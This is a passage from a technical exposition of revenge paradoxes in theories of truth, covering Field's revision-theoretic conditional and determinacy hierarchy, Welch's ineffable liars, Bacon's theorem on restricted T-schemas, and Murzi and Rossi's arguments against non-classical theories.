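2. At each later stage that directly follows another, A → B has the value 1 if A's value at the last stage was no higher than B's, and 0 if it was higher. Build a new fixed point.
3. A limit stage, such as ω, has no last stage before it. There A → B takes the value it had settled on at the earlier stages, or ½ if it had not settled on 1 or 0.

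A sentence's final value is 1 if it eventually reaches 1 and stays there, 0 if it eventually reaches 0 and stays there, and ½ otherwise. Field accepts sentences whose final value is 1. The stages run through all the ordinals, and at some of them, which Field calls acceptable points, every sentence has its final value. The first acceptable point is Δ₀.

In every fixed point A and "A is true" have the same value, so from stage 1 on the conditionals between them have the value 1 in both directions. That gives the whole T-schema, including "λ if and only if not λ", which would be a contradiction in classical logic. It is harmless in Field's logic because the inference from A → not A to "not A", a form of reductio, is invalid. "Every true sentence is true", which Kripke's fixed point leaves out, also holds if "every" is expressed with the new conditional. If A and B both obey excluded middle,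 A → B has the same final value as "not A or B", so set theory and physics keep their classical logic. Vann McGee, in *Field's Logic of Truth*, credits Field with making something very close to sustained ordinary reasoning possible.

The Curry sentence *c*, which is now "*c* is true → 1 = 0", never settles.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
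| *c* | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

At stage 1 *c* has the value 0 because its previous value, ½, is greater than 0. At stage 2 it has the value 1 because its previous value, 0, is not greater than 0, and so on. Its final value is ½. Contraction fails, as it must, because *c* → (*c* → 1 = 0) amounts to *c* → *c* and has the value 1, whereas *c* → 1 = 0 amounts to *c* and has the value ½.

Modus ponens is valid in the sense that B has final value 1 whenever A and A → B do. But the sentence "(*c* and (*c* → 1 = 0)) → 1 = 0" is equivalent to *c*, so its final value is ½. Field can therefore use modus ponens but cannot assert that it always preserves truth. In *On artifacts and truth-preservation*, Shawn Standefer criticizes the theory for its treatment of claims about truth-preservation and its assessments of validity. He adds that one way of repairing the first makes the second worse.

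### Determinately true

Field defines DA as "A and not (A → not A)". The conditional A → not A has the value 0 if A had the value 1 at the previous stage, and the value 1 if A had the value ½ or 0. So, except at stage 0 and the limit stages, DA has the same value as A if A had the value 1 at the previous stage, and the value 0 otherwise. Welch reads DA as "A holds now, and it did at the last stage".

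For λ the calculation is short.

1. λ is equivalent to its own negation, so it has the value ½ in every fixed point.
2. Its value is therefore never higher than that of "not λ", and λ → not λ has the value 1 from stage 1 on.
3. So "not (λ → not λ)" has the value 0, and Dλ, a conjunction with this as one of its parts, has the value 0 too.
4. The final value of "not Dλ" is 1.

The same calculation works for "not λ". Field can therefore assert that λ is neither determinately true nor determinately false, which is close to what the gap theorist wanted to say. But he does not assert that λ is not true, because that is λ itself, and he rejects both λ and its negation.

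D obeys release (DA implies A), and Field may infer DA once he has accepted A. But the conditional A → DA does not hold in general. It has the value 0 for λ, because λ has the value ½ and Dλ has the value 0.

Kripke could not add an operator that always maps ½ to 0, because a sentence that used it to deny its own determinate truth would have no possible value. Field's determinacy operator D maps the liar sentence λ to 0, but its effect on a sentence with final value ½ depends on all the values that sentence takes during the construction.

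### The first revenge sentence

Let Q₁ be the sentence "Q₁ is not determinately true". Given transparent truth, Q₁ is equivalent to "not DQ₁", and so to "not Q₁, or Q₁ → not Q₁". If the conditional has the value 1 at some stage, so does Q₁, since one true disjunct makes the disjunction true. If the conditional has the value 0, Q₁ has the same value as "not Q₁", so it gets ½, as λ does.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage ω |
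|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ → not Q₁ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Q₁ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| DQ₁ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| DDQ₁ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Q₁ alternates between 1 and ½ and has the final value ½. DQ₁ alternates between 0 and ½, so its final value is also ½, and Field cannot assert that Q₁ is not determinately true. That claim is Q₁ itself, and asserting it would lead to a contradiction. But DQ₁ never has the value 1, so DDQ₁ has the value 0 from stage 1 on, and Field can assert that Q₁ is not determinately determinately true.

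This is enough to classify Q₁, but the new classification leads to the sentence Q₂, "Q₂ is not determinately determinately true". The values of Q₂ repeat every three stages.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₂ | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| DQ₂ | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| DDQ₂ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| DDDQ₂ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

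It takes three applications of D to refute Q₂. In general, Q*ₙ* repeatedly has the value ½ for one stage and then 1 for *n* stages, and it takes *n* + 1 applications of D to get the value 0. These sentences all have the final value ½, so the final value does not determine how many applications each one needs.

### Iterating past the finite levels

D^n stands for *n* applications of D. The hierarchy continues past the finite levels, because the truth predicate lets a speaker combine them. D^ω A is the sentence that D^n A is true for every *n*, D^(ω+1) A is D applied to D^ω A, and so on. The sentence Q_ω, "not D^ω Q_ω", has the value ½ at stage 0 and at limit stages, and 1 everywhere else. So D^ω Q_ω is never 1, and D^(ω+1) Q_ω has the final value 0.

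To iterate D up to an ordinal α, a speaker needs a way to describe an ordering of that length. Computer programs can generate orderings of every length below the first nonrecursive ordinal, the one at which Kripke's construction stops for arithmetic. According to Welch, Field first claimed only that D can be iterated up to some recursive ordinal, and later that it can be iterated through all the recursive ordinals. Field's book discusses how to go further without making an operator's strength depend on which ordering the speaker chose. *Truth, logical validity and determinateness* (Welch, 2011) is a separate commentary on the subject.

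The more often we iterate D, the longer even ordinary truths such as "0 = 0" take to count as determinately true. At stage 0 all conditionals have the value ½, so D(0 = 0) has the value ½ there and reaches 1 only at stage 1. DD(0 = 0) reaches 1 only at stage 2, because D(0 = 0) must have had the value 1 one stage earlier. D^n(0 = 0) reaches 1 at stage *n*, and D^ω(0 = 0) at stage ω. Every sentence that ever settles on 1 or 0 does so before Δ₀, so the language cannot contain an iteration of D of length Δ₀, because applying it to "0 = 0" would give a sentence that settles on 1 only at Δ₀ or later.

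### Why there is no strongest operator

A critic will ask for an operator D\* that sums up the whole hierarchy, so that D\*A means that A is determinately true in the strongest possible sense. Field denies that there is one. Suppose that D\* satisfied three conditions:

- D\*A implies A.
- Whoever has established A may infer D\*A.
- "D\*A or not D\*A" always holds.

Then "not D\*" would be both exhaustive and exclusive, which Beall's result rules out. By the first and third conditions, "A or not D\*A" always holds, and by the second, A and "not D\*A" together lead to a contradiction. If Q\* is the sentence "not D\*Q\*", both D\*Q\* and "not D\*Q\*" would follow. Each D^α in Field's hierarchy satisfies the first two conditions but not the third.

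In Field's model, a critic cannot give up the third condition and keep the idea of a strongest operator, because a strongest operator would automatically satisfy that condition. If D\* were strongest, putting another D in front of it would add nothing, so D\*A and DD\*A would always have the same value. Suppose D\*A has a value below 1 at some stage. Then DD\*A has the value 0 at the next stage, and so does D\*A. The same argument applies at every later stage, including limit stages, so D\*A stays at 0. Hence D\*A either keeps the value 1 or falls to 0 for good, and excluded middle holds for it.

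Unlike Tarski's hierarchy, Field's has a single truth predicate that applies to every sentence of the language, and all the levels of determinateness belong to that language. But Field gives up the same kind of generalization that Tarski did. For each liar in the series, some level lets Field say that it is defective, but no level lets him say this of all of them.

### Welch's ineffable liars

Even the claim that some level classifies each liar needs a qualification. Philip Welch calculated exactly how far the hierarchy extends when the underlying language is about the natural numbers. To get past the recursive ordinals, he uses sentences of Field's language as names for ordinals. A sentence that settles on 1 or 0 names the stage at which it settles. A formula of Field's language expresses "B settles before C", and its final value is 1 or 0 if both sentences settle and ½ if either does not.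 So for any sentence C there is an operator D^C, where D^C A means that D^B A is true for every B that settles before C.

If C settles, D^C is a genuine level of determinateness. Welch proved that the levels obtained this way reach every ordinal below Δ₀, and that no ordering the language defines without borderline cases is longer than Δ₀. Field had described the length of the hierarchy as fuzzy, but Welch concludes in the slides *On Field's "Saving Truth from Paradox"* that the hierarchy breaks down "not fuzzily, but precisely, at Δ₀". Field can accept both descriptions. The limit is an exact ordinal in classical set theory, but "C settles" is not bivalent for every C in Field's own language, so a speaker of that language cannot say exactly where the hierarchy ends.

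A speaker can form the sentence Q_C, "not D^C Q_C", using a sentence C that never settles. Welch showed that for some such C, D^B Q_C has the final value ½ for every B that does settle, so no genuine level of determinateness refutes Q_C. He calls these sentences Q_C ineffable liars.

The proof uses sentences C that behave very irregularly. If we ran the construction only up to some stage below Δ₀, C might appear to have settled at a late point, although it later changes again. Welch found a C for which this happens repeatedly, with the apparent settling point as late as we like. So for any B that really does settle, there are always later stages at which C appears to have settled after B. At such a stage Q_C behaves like an ordinary liar from a level higher than B's, so D^B Q_C has a value other than 0. Since this keeps happening, D^B Q_C never settles on 0.

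The published version, *Some observations on truth hierarchies* (2014), presents the ineffable liars as a response to Field's claim that the conditional shows that his theory is free of revenge problems. Whether they damage the theory depends on what Field promised. They do not lead to a contradiction, and Field can decline to accept either Q_C or its negation. But if D is meant to let us say of each defective sentence that it is defective, it fails for Q_C.

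Chris Scambler's *Ineffability and revenge* (2020) gives a more general account of the phenomenon and argues that the ineffable sentences are less like liars than Welch made them seem. *On Ineffable Liars*, a 2017 talk at the Kurt Gödel Research Center, also concludes that Field's project survives. They have a point, since Q_C differs from λ and the Q*ₙ*. Q₁ denies that it has a property we can state and understand, whereas Q_C denies that it is determinately true at a level that does not exist, because C never settles. It is not surprising that such a sentence is hard to classify.

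### "Having value 1"

Another way to object is to look outside Field's language for the strongest operator. Field describes sentences as having the final value 1, and whether a sentence has that value seems to be a classical, all-or-nothing matter. Let P be the sentence "P does not have value 1". If P has value 1, it is acceptable, so what it says holds and it does not have value 1. So P does not have value 1. But this proves P, so P ought to have value 1.

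Priest presses this objection, relying on the role of value 1 in defining validity. Field answers that "having value 1" is model-relative, and *Propositions, Properties, and Paradox* (Field 2026) gives two reasons. The first is Tarski's theorem, which rules out defining value 1 for one's whole language. We can define it only for a model whose domain is a set, and no set contains everything. Such a model assigns the wrong value even to some sentences that do not contain "true". For example, if there are inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist, then there is a model that contains only the sets below the first of them. In that model, "There are inaccessible cardinals" has value 0 although it is true, and "Either there are inaccessible cardinals or λ is true" has value ½ although it is also true.

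The other reason is that the proof that Kripke's construction reaches a fixed point depends on the domain having a definite size, so it fails if the domain is not a set.

These points resolve the problem posed by P, the sentence that says P does not have value 1 in M, where M is a model that we can define. If P has value 1 in M, P is false. If P does not have value 1 in M, P is true. Either way, having value 1 in M differs from being true, and we already knew that this happens with models.

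Field weakens the link between his model and logical validity. He suggests, in a passage quoted in Welch's slides, that the genuine logical validities are "some effectively generable subset" of the inferences that preserve value 1. The model then serves only to prove consistency. This answers Priest, but Field has to defend his logic in another way, such as by pointing out how much of our ordinary use of "true" it preserves. Welch complains that so far there is a list of principles that the model validates, but no theory for which it is the natural model. He thinks Kripke did better here, since the least fixed point comes with a definite logic and a set of axioms.

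Lorenzo Rossi (2019) is not satisfied with the strategy of setting aside everything that belongs to the model. He argues that a revenge paradox built from a theory's own model theory can reveal a real limit on what the theory can express.

### Higher-order languages

Field's first reason assumes that a model's domain must be a set. Agustín Rayo and Welch question this in "Field on Revenge" (2007). Second-order quantifiers generalize in predicate position, as in "There is something that Socrates and Plato both are", and a speaker can use them to describe an interpretation whose domain is not a set, as Rossi later did for contextualism. With enough higher-order vocabulary, one could describe the intended interpretation of Field's language, which covers absolutely everything, and define what it is for a sentence to have value 1 under that interpretation. This notion would not be model-relative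 in Field's sense, and it would make P paradoxical again unless it belonged only to a richer language.

The objection requires classical logic for the higher-order vocabulary, which Field has a reason to resist. In the 2026 paper he argues that properties give rise to the same paradoxes as sentences. The property of not instantiating itself leads to Russell's paradox, and replacing talk of properties with quantification in predicate position does not help. Defenders of classical higher-order logic avoid the paradox by sorting predicates into types and forbidding a predicate to apply to others of its own type. Field finds this unnatural because he thinks it should make sense to say that being an electron is not itself an electron. If he is right, the higher-order vocabulary needs a non-classical logic just as "true" does, and "P has value 1" may not obey excluded middle.

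If Field is wrong, and typed quantifiers over absolutely everything make sense, then a speaker can use them to define a classical notion of value 1 that Field's language cannot contain. Truth for Field's language would then require a stronger language, much as Tarski thought. Field's claim to have escaped revenge therefore depends on a view about higher-order logic that many philosophers reject, and the paradoxes of truth alone cannot settle who is right.

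### The classical metatheory

Hannes Leitgeb's chapter in the same 2007 volume is about Field's metatheory. Field uses classical set theory to show that his non-classical logic is consistent, and it may seem odd that the proof relies on principles the theory does not accept in general.

Field can answer, as Beall did on behalf of such theorists in general, that he accepts classical logic for set theory. The 2003 paper claims that the language can include its own metalanguage, and this is correct for the model theory, which is just more set theory. The metatheory contains no truth predicate for the whole language, so it does not need the weaker logic.

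The answer leaves open how the language as a whole, as opposed to a model of it, gets its meaning. The set theory in Field's language can describe set-sized models of that language, but not its intended interpretation. The theory is incomplete for someone who expects a semantic theory to explain this, but Field does not think he has to provide such an explanation.

Welch reports that Field's model construction, for a language about the natural numbers, needs a principle called Π¹₃ comprehension, which asserts the existence of very complicated sets of numbers. He says this principle is stronger than anything needed elsewhere in ordinary mathematics, and far beyond the systems that proof theorists have analysed. He asks whether there is a simpler proof that Field's principles are consistent.

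### What Field has changed

Field never meant his 2008 conditional to be the ordinary English "if". In *Precis of saving truth from paradox*, Field (2010) wrote that there was no hope of treating the paradoxes that involve the ordinary conditional until there was a good theory of how it behaves without them. The 2008 conditional also has trouble with restricted generalizations, such as "All ravens are black", which logicians usually express as "For every *x*, if *x* is a raven then *x* is black". It should be a law that if everything is B, then all A's are B, but the 2008 theory asserts the negation of a simple instance, λ → (0 = 0 → λ). The inner conditional has the value 0 from stage 1 on, because 1 is higher than ½, so the whole conditional has the value 0 from stage 2 on, because ½ is higher than 0.

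Field now uses different conditionals for different purposes. In *Indicative Conditionals, Restricted Quantification, and Naive Truth* he extends Kripke's theory with a conditional of the kind that Robert Stalnaker proposed for English. Roughly, "if A then B" is true when B is true in the circumstances where A is true that are most like the actual ones. He combines this with a second conditional for restricted generalizations.

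Field (2025), in *Revisionism Revisited*, revises the construction. He replaces the rule for limit stages, changes how the theory is extended from three values to a continuum, and suggests a new treatment of "every" that gives better laws for restricted generalizations. In his 2026 paper, he says that small changes to his earlier revision rule yield dramatic improvements.

The new limit rule also matters for the results about the hierarchy, because Welch's proofs depend on the old rule and do not automatically carry over to the revised theory. Welch found that almost any change to what happens between limit stages leaves the lengths of Field's construction the same, because the old limit rule overrides the change. He also reproduced the ineffable liars in an earlier construction by Hans Herzberger, which uses the old limit rule but has no special conditional. He doubted that the nature of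 truth justified the old rule.

Another change concerns how much mathematics the theory can prove. Critics such as Halbach and Leon Horsten had pointed out that theories of truth with a non-classical logic prove much less about numbers than their classical rivals. Field replies in *The Power of Naive Truth* (2022) that a non-classical theory based on arithmetic can carry out all of classical predicative analysis, the part of the theory of real numbers that defines each set only in terms of things already defined. There and in "Well-Behaved Truth" (2026), he develops a classical notion of a well-behaved proposition. Classical logic applies to all well-behaved propositions, and every proposition either is or is not well-behaved.

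This seems to invite revenge. Let ν be "ν is not a well-behaved truth". If ν were well-behaved, classical logic would apply to it and the liar argument would yield a contradiction. So ν is not well-behaved, and therefore not a well-behaved truth. That is ν itself, so ν is true. This is consistent, because a truth need not be well-behaved. But "not well-behaved" then cannot describe what is wrong with λ, since it also applies to ν, which has nothing wrong with it. Field notes that many sentences count as ill-behaved even though Kripke would have said that they express propositions.

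The 2026 paper also extends the paradoxes beyond sentences. Kripke had said that liar sentences do not express propositions. Field replies that someone mistaken about which room he is in can believe that the speaker in a certain room is saying something untrue, without realizing that he is that speaker, and that this belief must have an object. He also shows that self-reference does not depend on language. Using only properties and the instantiation relation, he constructs a proposition that denies its own truth in the same sense as a liar sentence produced by diagonalization.

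Identity between propositions then leads to its own Curry paradox. Let *k* be the proposition that *k* is identical to some absurd proposition, such as that 1 = 0. If propositions were identical whenever they had the same truth value in all possible circumstances, *k* would be true if it was false and false if it was true. Field avoids this with a revision process like the one for the conditional. In this process, *k* counts as identical to the absurd proposition at one stage and not at the next, and Field takes two propositions to be identical only if they count as identical at every stage from some point on. So *k* is not identical to the absurd proposition, and is therefore false, although the two are false in exactly the same circumstances. Unlike conditionals, identity claims are always either true or false.

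## Two general arguments that revenge cannot be avoided

Field accepts ν, "ν is not a well-behaved truth", although he classifies ν as not well-behaved. Every theory that keeps classical logic and restricts the T-schema to a class of safe sentences is in much the same position. William Reinhardt argued along these lines in 1986, and Andrew Bacon proves the general result in *Can The Classical Logician Avoid The Revenge Paradoxes* (2014). Murzi and Rossi give a parallel argument against theories that keep capture and release but weaken the logic.

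### Healthy sentences and the restricted T-schema

A classical theorist has to deny that λ is true if and only if λ, so she owes an explanation of why the T-schema fails for λ when it works for "Snow is white". Most explanations point to some feature of the sentence, such as being ungrounded or expressing no proposition. Bacon borrows a metaphor from Tarski and calls sentences with the troublesome feature diseased and all others healthy. The theorist can then state where the T-schema is safe:

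If "A" is healthy, then "A" is true if and only if A.

Bacon argues that the theorist needs every instance of this restricted T-schema. If one failed, the T-schema would fail for a sentence without the feature that she says causes its failure for λ, so her explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

Now let C be the sentence "C is not both healthy and true".

1. Suppose that C is healthy. By the restricted T-schema, C is true if and only if C.
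2. Suppose also that C is true. Then C holds, so C is not both healthy and true, which contradicts the two suppositions. So if C is healthy, it is not true.
3. Still supposing that C is healthy, we now have that C is not true, and so not both healthy and true. That is C itself, so by line 1 C is true. This contradicts line 2.
4. So C is not healthy.
5. So C is not both healthy and true, which is C.

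The theory proves C and also proves that C is diseased. The proof uses only classical logic, enough arithmetic for self-reference, and the restricted T-schema, so it works for any meaning of "healthy". This result is not a contradiction, but the theory becomes inconsistent if it also has a rule for inferring "'A' is healthy" from a proof of A, since line 5 would then yield "C is healthy".

A classical theorist must therefore give up some instances of the restricted T-schema or prove sentences that she calls diseased. Vann McGee gives up instances of the schema. In his theory, anyone who has proved A may infer that A is definitely true. If "healthy" means "definitely true or definitely false", this rule and the restricted T-schema together lead to contradiction, so his theory cannot contain the schema. He therefore cannot rule out that some sentence is definitely true even though its instance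 of the T-schema fails.

Horwich's proposal to keep every instance of the T-schema except those that lead to paradox has the other outcome. If we read "healthy" as "does not lead to paradox", Horwich has to accept C, which by his own account leads to paradox.

### Kripke's theory in classical logic

We can close off Kripke's construction by counting every sentence outside the extension of "true" as not true. The resulting language obeys classical logic, and in it λ holds although "λ is true" does not.

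Solomon Feferman gave axioms for these closed-off models in a theory known as KF, after Kripke and Feferman. For example, a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are true, and "A is not true" is true if and only if the negation of A is true. Logicians often add a consistency axiom, on which no sentence is true together with its negation. The theory then proves λ:

1. Suppose that λ is true. Since λ is the sentence "λ is not true", that sentence is true.
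2. By the axiom about "A is not true", the negation of λ is true.
3. This contradicts the consistency axiom, so λ is not true.
4. Line 3 is λ.

Without the consistency axiom, KF proves neither λ nor its negation. If we instead add the axiom that every sentence or its negation is true, the theory proves that λ is true and also proves the negation of λ.

With the consistency axiom, KF is an instance of Bacon's theorem. Let "healthy" mean that a sentence or its negation is true. The restricted T-schema is then a theorem. Every true sentence is healthy, so "C is not both healthy and true" amounts to "C is not true", and C is λ. The consistency axiom is itself not healthy. Its instance "λ and the negation of λ are not both true" has the value ½ in Kripke's construction, and KF proves that this instance is not true.

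In *Axioms for Determinate Truth* (2008), Feferman took from Russell the idea that every predicate has a domain of significance, outside which applying the predicate makes no sense. For "true", that domain contains the determinate sentences, those that are true or have a true negation. The T-schema holds for all of them. λ cannot be determinate, since its instance of the T-schema is contradictory. So λ is not true, and once again the theory proves λ.

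Kentaro Fujimoto and Volker Halbach separate truth from determinateness in *Classical Determinate Truth I* (2024). They use determinateness only to restrict the T-schema, and let truth behave classically. The negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true, so there are no gaps or gluts. Either λ or its negation is true, though neither is determinate. Bacon's theorem still applies, so the theory proves the sentence C, which says "C is not both determinate and true", and also proves that C is not determinate. This does not show that C is untrue, because a sentence can be true without being determinate.

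### Is it a defect to prove a diseased sentence?

The answer depends on what "healthy" is for. If the word only marks the sentences for which the T-schema is safe, nothing is wrong with proving C, and calling C diseased is a useful warning. In KF the T-schema does fail for C, because C holds and is not true.

A problem arises if "healthy" also marks the sentences we may assert. In KF with the consistency axiom, every healthy sentence that the theory proves is true, but the theory also proves the untrue sentence λ. Someone who accepts the theory therefore cannot endorse it by saying "Everything this theory proves is true", because the theory refutes that claim. Maudlin faces the same problem when he asserts that λ is not true. Bacon finds Maudlin's rules for assertion arbitrary, because they let us assert the negation of an ungrounded simple sentence but never the simple sentence itself. Fujimoto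 and Halbach avoid the problem as long as assertions need not be determinate.

In *Some remarks on extending and interpreting theories with a partial predicate for truth*, Reinhardt instead suggested treating KF as an instrument. We reason in it freely but accept A only if KF proves that A is true, so we never accept λ. This raises the question of whether proofs of the sentences we accept need to use sentences we don't accept. Halbach and Horsten's rules avoid using such sentences but prove fewer statements about numbers than KF does.

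Bacon also objects that a theory can always restrict the T-schema safely by calling far too many sentences diseased. If a theorist called every sentence containing "true" diseased, her T-schema would be safe, but she would have to call the logical truth "If 'Snow is white' is true, then 'Snow is white' is true" diseased. She also could not explain why λ causes trouble and "'Snow is white' is true" does not.

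Some paradoxes about disease remain even if we allow ourselves to assert diseased sentences. In 1970, Hans Herzberger found one about groundedness that does not involve assertion. A sentence is grounded if it depends only on grounded sentences. No grounded sentence depends on itself. The paradox concerns the sentence "Every grounded sentence is true or false".

1. This sentence depends on all the grounded sentences and on no others.
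2. So every sentence that it depends on is grounded, and it is grounded too.
3. By line 1 it therefore depends on itself, so it is not grounded.

Bacon also applies his theorem to contextualists. Let L be the sentence "No utterance of L is true". A theorist who concludes that no utterance of L is true has to say so by uttering L, and by her own account that utterance is not true. A contextualist will reply that the theorist's final use of "true" covers more than the earlier ones. As with the Superliar, this reply works only if nobody can talk about all utterances and all contexts at once.

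### The revision theory

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's revision theory also keeps classical logic, but it treats "true" as a circular concept. The T-schema then works as a rule for improving a guess about which sentences are true. We can start with any guess, and at each later stage "true" applies to exactly the sentences that held at the stage before. Suppose we first guess that nothing is true. The table lists whether each sentence holds.

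| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" is true | no | yes | yes | yes |
| λ: λ is not true | yes | no | yes | no |
| k: k is true | no | no | no | no |

λ holds at stage 0 because nothing counts as true there. At stage 1 it therefore counts as true, so it does not hold, and it alternates in this way forever. A different guess can only shift the pattern by one stage. The truth-teller k keeps whatever value the guess gives it. "'Snow is white' is true" settles on "yes" after every guess. A sentence is stably true if it holds at every stage from some point on, whatever the initial guess.

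The theory explains well why reasoning about λ feels like going around in a circle, since each step of the liar argument corresponds to a step in the table. There are no truth-value gaps, and "λ or not λ" holds at every stage. But calling λ unstable introduces a new notion, so we can form the sentence "This sentence is not stably true".

1. Suppose that the sentence is stably true. Then what it denies is the case, so it does not hold at any stage. So it is not stably true.
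2. Since it is not stably true, what it says is the case. So it holds at every stage, whatever the guess, and is stably true after all.

This argument assumes that "stably true" has one fixed meaning at every stage, but a language whose own truth predicate is revised cannot contain such an expression. Bacon reports that Gupta and Belnap add a stability predicate to the language without inconsistency. But their construction lets us infer that a sentence is stable once we have proved it, so by Bacon's theorem the theory cannot contain the T-schema restricted to stable sentences. Stability therefore does not exclude every sentence for which the T-schema fails.

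Bjørdal (2026), in *Visibilism and Visibility Theory*, keeps a principle linking stability to what holds, and accepts diseased theorems instead. His theory uses a similar sequence of stages, and a sentence is "visible" at a stage if it held at every stage from some earlier one up to, but not including, that stage. Bjørdal accepts what holds at a particular late stage, κ\*, by which every sentence that ever comes to hold permanently has done so. The sentence "This sentence is not visible" alternates between holding and not holding before κ\*, so it is not visible at κ\* and therefore holds there. This makes it visible at the next stage, where it does not hold. The principle that whatever is visible holds is thus correct at κ\* but fails one stage later. Bjørdal takes this principle as an axiom and proves that it is not visible.

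### Bacon's way out

Bacon thinks the mistake is to look for the disease in sentences. He replaces the predicate "healthy" with the operator "it is clear that". "It is clear that snow is white" is about snow, just as "It is possible that snow is white" is, and doesn't mention any sentence. His principle is:

If it is clear that A, or clear that not A, then "A" is true if and only if A.

This differs from the restricted T-schema because the condition concerns whether A, not whether "A" is true. To see why this matters, let R be the sentence "R is not clearly true". The usual reasoning would go as follows.

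1. Suppose that R is clearly true. Clear truths obey release, so R is not clearly true. This contradicts the supposition.
2. So R is not clearly true. We have just proved this, and it is R, so R is clearly true.

Bacon rejects the use of release at line 1. From the supposition that it is clear that R is true, his principle yields only that "R is true" is true. To infer that R is not clearly true, we would also need to know that it is clear whether R is clearly true.

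On Bacon's view, a sentence can be clearly true while what it appears to say is not the case, because it may say something else. He assumes that if a sentence says that A, then it is true if and only if A. In classical logic it follows that no sentence can say of itself that it is not true, because such a sentence would be true if and only if it was not true. So λ does not say that λ is not true, even though it consists of those words. Bacon prefers the view that λ expresses some proposition, but he doesn't think a solution has to tell us which one. λ is either true or not true, and it is unclear which, much as it can be unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald. We should not assert either. Field recommends degree of belief 0 in both λ and its negation, while Bacon recommends degrees strictly between 0 and 1 for anyone who is certain that the matter is unclear.

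If R is clearly true, then it is unclear whether R is clearly true. If R is not clearly true, then either it is unclear whether R is clearly true, or it is unclear whether this is unclear. Bacon therefore declines to say that R is defective. Field's operator D expresses a series of ever broader notions of defectiveness, and Priest objected that Field cannot express the general notion behind them. Bacon has only one notion of defectiveness, which he can express, though it is sometimes unclear whether it applies, as with most vague words.

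Bacon proves that a theory with these principles is consistent. In it, truth commutes with "not", "and" and "every", so every sentence is true or false. But the theory has a rule that lets us infer "it is clear that A" from a proof of A, and unlimited use of this rule leads to the defect that McGee found in the Friedman–Sheard theory. Bacon therefore prefers to limit how many times a proof may use the rule. The limited theories have models based on the ordinary natural numbers, and he can still say that his axioms are clear, clearly clear, and so on up to some limit.

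The way out has two drawbacks. Someone who learns that "The gate was open" is clearly true can conclude that the gate was open only if it is also clear whether the gate was open. This condition is easily met for gates, so the restriction matters mainly for remarks about truth. The larger drawback is that λ doesn't say what it appears to say. "λ", "not" and "true" all seem to have their ordinary meanings in it, and Bacon's main reason for denying that they combine in the ordinary way is that classical logic requires it. Someone who finds this harder to believe than a failure of excluded middle has no reason to accept his view.

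### Theories that restrict the structural rules

Murzi and Rossi's argument covers the theories that weaken classical logic, including those that restrict the structural rules. One of these is Elia Zardini's 2011 theory, which gives up contraction and so prevents the supposition "λ is true" from being used twice.

Giving up contraction requires care with "every". Nicolai, Piazza and Tesi (2022), in *Non-contractive logics, paradoxes, and multiplicative quantifiers*, show that capture and release are consistent with a logic without contraction if "every" obeys the usual rules. Zardini wanted a stronger "every", which works like an infinitely long "and" whose parts each use up their own suppositions. Nicolai and colleagues list several problems that logicians have found with his system. It becomes inconsistent when we add certain basic arithmetical functions, and its consistency proof has a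 gap. It is inconsistent even without arithmetic if we allow phrases like "For every number *x*, snow is white", where *x* does not appear in "snow is white". Zardini's "every" turns that phrase into "Snow is white, and snow is white, and ..." without end, so anyone who supposes it can use "Snow is white" as often as they like, which restores the effect of contraction. The first system of Nicolai and colleagues avoids these problems, so they are not objections to giving up contraction itself.

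Pablo Cobreros, Paul Égré, Ripley and Robert van Rooij restrict chaining instead. They use Kripke's three values and count an argument as valid unless its premises can all have the value 1 while its conclusion has the value 0. λ always has the value ½, so the argument from "0 = 0" to λ is valid, and so is the argument from λ to "1 = 0". But the argument from "0 = 0" to "1 = 0" is not valid, so we cannot chain the first two arguments. Ripley's *Revising Up* presents the approach as a way to strengthen classical logic, since it keeps all of classical logic's valid arguments along with capture and release.

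None of these theorists want to do ordinary mathematics in a weak logic, so they rely on classical recapture, the principle that classical logic holds for any sentence that meets a certain condition. The condition differs between families of theories.

| Family | Classical logic holds for A if | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Paracomplete | "A or not A" holds | Field, Yablo |
| Paraconsistent | A and "not A" together imply every sentence | Priest, Beall |
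| Without contraction | A implies "A and A" | Zardini |
| Without chaining | we may chain arguments through A | Ripley, Cobreros and colleagues |

Murzi and Rossi call a sentence unparadoxical if it meets the condition, and paradoxical if supposing that it meets the condition leads to absurdity. "0 = 0" is unparadoxical and λ is paradoxical. They consider this a minimal lesson of the liar paradox, and think any defender of these theories should be able to state it in her own language.

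### "This sentence is not true, and it is unparadoxical"

For a paraconsistent theory such as Priest's, two rules give the meaning of "unparadoxical":

- Introduction: if we can derive every sentence from A and "not A", then A is unparadoxical.
- Elimination: if A is unparadoxical, then A and "not A" together imply every sentence.

Let τ (tau) be the sentence "τ is not true, and τ is unparadoxical".

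1. Suppose τ and "not τ". From τ it follows that τ is unparadoxical. By elimination, every sentence follows.
2. Line 1 derived every sentence from τ and "not τ". So by introduction, τ is unparadoxical.
3. Suppose τ. Then τ is not true, and so not τ. By line 1, every sentence follows. By reductio, which is valid in LP, we can conclude "not τ".
4. From "not τ" it follows that τ is not true. Together with line 2, this is τ itself.
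5. We now have both τ and "not τ", so by line 1 every sentence follows.

This makes the theories of Priest and Beall trivial if we add "unparadoxical" with both rules. The same sentence makes the theories of Ripley and of Cobreros and colleagues trivial when "unparadoxical" is defined by chaining.

Murzi and Rossi argue against Field's theory using the sentence ρ (rho), "If ρ is true, then ρ is paradoxical". The assumption "ρ or not ρ" leads to absurdity, so ρ is paradoxical. But then the second half of ρ holds, so ρ holds. So does "ρ or not ρ", and absurdity follows. A longer version of this argument applies to Zardini's theory. Murzi and Rossi (2021) extend the strategy to theories that restrict even the rule that A follows from A.

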